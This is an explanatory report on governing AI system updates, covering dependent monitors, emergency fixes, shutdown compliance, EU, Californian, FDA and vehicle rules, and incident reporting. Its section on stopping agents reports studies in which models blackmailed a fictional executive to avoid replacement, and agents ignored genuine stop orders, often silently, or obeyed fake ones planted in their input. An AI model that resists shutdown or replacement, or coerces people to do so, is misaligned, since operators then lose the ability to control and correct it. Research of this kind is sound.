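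A monitoring system can become less reliable when another system it depends on is updated. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them afterwards. The second system uses the risk rating to set how readily it sounds an alarm. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the monitoring system may work less well although its own software hasn't changed. Neither supplier would find the problem by testing its own product.

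When a monitor needs an update, engineers can change it before or after the model, and run the old and new monitors together for a while. This uses extra computing time and produces two sets of alerts. It also takes longer, which is a serious drawback for security fixes. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting a known hole. If engineers try the fix on a few machines for a week before releasing it widely, the other machines have about a 7% chance of a break-in during that week. If the trial lowers the chance of a harmful fault in the fix from 3% to 1%, waiting makes sense only if a fault would do at least three times as much harm as a break-in.

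An emergency route for security fixes is therefore reasonable, with fewer stages and a full review afterwards. It should carry only the fix, because if a new model is included in the same package, people will learn to call every release urgent.

### When an agent has to accept being stopped

A padlock on a robot's power switch keeps the robot off regardless of its software, but an AI agent often receives an order to stop as text, like any other instruction, and can keep working. Researchers have tested how often agents continue after such an order, and whether models try to prevent their own replacement.

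The best-known experiment on replacement is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025). A model working as an email agent in a fictional company learned that another system was about to replace it and found compromising information about the person responsible for the replacement. In one version, where the model's goal also conflicted with the company's, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed that person in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

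Critics object that the story was contrived and left the model few other ways to keep its goal, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary office work. The researchers agreed that the set-up was artificial, and they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. But an artificial set-up can also lower the rate of blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the numbers are best read as evidence that such behaviour is possible.

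In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents comply with plain requests to shut down. They inserted an order to stop at different points in records of agents at work and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with six kinds of order, such as a direct "stop now" or a notice that the computers were needed for an emergency. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

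The results for individual models on the command-line tasks vary much more. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the agents came across a fake order to stop in the material they were working on, so that stopping was the mistake:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
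| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that cannot verify orders tends either to ignore genuine orders to stop or to obey unauthorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when it should have, but anyone who could add text to its input could usually stop it too. Signed orders make both mistakes easier to avoid, but they add another service that has to be running during an outage.

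An agent may fail to stop for reasons other than self-preservation. In 39% of the non-compliant answers on the command-line tasks, the agent called the order suspicious, and in 22% it put the task first, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one. In 18.5% of the answers counted as non-compliant in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Some agents do seem to put their work ahead of a genuine order, since 61% of the non-compliant answers in those sessions came after the signature had been verified.

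The dispute over realism applies here too. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, the models saw a recorded history and their commands were never run. Outside judges found the tests built from real developers' sessions harder to recognise as tests. But the overall failure rate on those tests fell between the rates for the other two sets, so there is no sign that realism consistently raises or lowers the rate.

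Even a low failure rate matters when there are many agents. At 1.4%, if an operator ordered 500 agents to stop for an update, about seven would keep working. Most of them might not announce it. In the tests without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator should therefore use external checks to confirm that each agent has stopped, and withdraw its access to files and tools before changing anything.

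### When the law requires a fresh assessment

The overseers described so far work inside the company. Laws require outside oversight after some changes, but they differ on how large the change must be.

The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system is on the market that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose (Article 3(23), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). After such a change, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment (Article 43(4), as published by SpringLex, 2024). The European Commission's Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

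Whether a change counts as substantial depends on what the supplier foresaw as well as on its size. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool may be substantial for one supplier and routine for another that had planned for it. CERRE points out that changes to instructions, filters and human oversight can alter a system's risk as much as new weights can. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about which changes count as substantial.

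Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for hiring, education and the Act's other listed uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and the rest of the high-risk rules will follow in 2028. The warehouse's robots may face a similar test sooner, because a new EU machinery regulation with its own definition of substantial modification applies from January 2027.

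California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (ZwillGen), covers only developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a transparency report by the time of deployment (DLA Piper, 2025), but they don't need approval. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the requirement applies when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A change to the harness alone, like the outdated instructions that made Grok post antisemitic replies, would probably not require a new report, because the requirement refers to the model.

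The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on changes with it beforehand in a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some changes outside the plan still need a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

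According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates and the *software update management system*, the manufacturer's process for handling them. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects a feature that the authorities approved, such as the brakes, and if so obtain an extended or new approval.

This regulation goes furthest in governing the transition itself. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or reach a safe state. If updating while driving would be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent anyone from driving the vehicle until the update has finished.

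| Rule | What triggers it | Consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | New conformity assessment | Most high-risk duties start in 2027 or 2028 |
| SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Public report | In force |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | New application | In use |
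| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved feature | Extended or new approval | In force, with revisions under way |

The vehicle rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) lists an April proposal to update the official guidance on judging how an update affects compliance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes another proposal that would let manufacturers apply for separate software approvals for cars already on the road and for new ones. This addresses the problem that cars of the same model can end up running several approved versions at once.

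### Approving each change or a range of changes

Supporters of reviewing every change can argue that it is hard to predict what new weights will do. A reviewer can test a finished version, but a reviewer who approves a plan has to trust that it covers the right problems. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibration was within an agreed plan and improved the product, but it could still have weakened the alarms on the ward.

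But reviewing each update individually is slow. If a company makes 50 updates a year and each review takes one person two weeks, it needs about two full-time reviewers. If it has only one, it may combine the updates into a few large releases, which are harder to test and diagnose. Urgent fixes also have to wait in the same queue.

Approving a range of changes in advance avoids the queue for approval, but regulators need to set the limits carefully. Suppose a regulator allows any update that lowers a cancer detector's sensitivity by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates could then lower it by five points without breaking the rule. Measuring each update against the originally approved version would prevent this. Suppliers also have a reason to ask for wide limits because, as CERRE notes, the scope of the first assessment determines who has to do the work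 of later ones.

Pre-approval should be limited to changes whose effect a fixed test can measure, such as retraining on newer data of the same kind. Adding a tool, weakening a safeguard or using the output for a new purpose should get a separate review. The supplier should also warn the owners of connected systems before a pre-approved update, so that they can test the updated system with their own. This testing adds work for hospitals and other customers, who may have less expertise than the supplier, but only they can see the whole chain of connected systems.

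In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a third approach for the most advanced models, a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described the shorter wait as an experiment and said it may be lengthened.

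A fixed waiting period adds proportionally more delay as development speeds up. If a new generation takes four months to develop, a 14-day wait adds about 12%. If AI cut development to two weeks, the same wait would double the time between generations. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four.

Whether a waiting period has ended is also harder to dispute than a test score. However, waiting produces no evidence by itself, and the period ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. It would protect people better if the developer had to complete specified tests during it and extend it when a result was bad. Anthropic has made a similar promise about a separate delay. It postponed the start of training for its next models from November 2026 to January 2027 and says it will wait longer if its safety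 work isn't ready.

### What an incident report should record

Reviewing any of these rules requires knowing whether failures followed changes, which public incident collections rarely show. Legally required reports may not help much either. SB 53 sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. Reports must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. They don't have to include which version was running or when it was last changed.

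Imagine that on the Wednesday of the staged rollout, one of the 12 updated warehouse robots hits a parked trolley. A useful report would include these fields:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| State, and time since it began | Staged rollout, 31 hours after the robot's update |
| Exact version of every part | Hashes of P8.1, the route planner, the scanner software and the settings |
| Latest change to anything connected, including by suppliers | New floor map, 3 hours earlier |
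| Who approved the change | Operations manager |
| Protections off or bypassed, and since when | None |
| What the system started from | Cold start, no saved tasks |
| Actions with an unknown outcome | One pallet move |
| State of the monitoring | Alerts on; near-miss baseline reset on Tuesday |
| When the fault entered, and when it showed | Unknown; Wednesday, 14:10 |
| Exposure | 12 updated robots, 1,900 trips, no other collision |
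| What people did next | Stopped the robot, copied its logs, then restored P7 |

The floor map entry may matter most, because without it an investigator would probably blame P8.1, the change everyone was watching. A later analyst can use the exposure figure to calculate a collision rate.

The form must allow "unknown" as an entry. If people are required to give an answer, they will guess, and a guess about when a fault entered the system is worse than a blank. The last field also records the order of work. Staff should copy the logs and saved state before a rollback, because restoring the old version can erase evidence of what the new one was doing. If people are still in danger, staff should stop the system first, even though some of the evidence may be lost.
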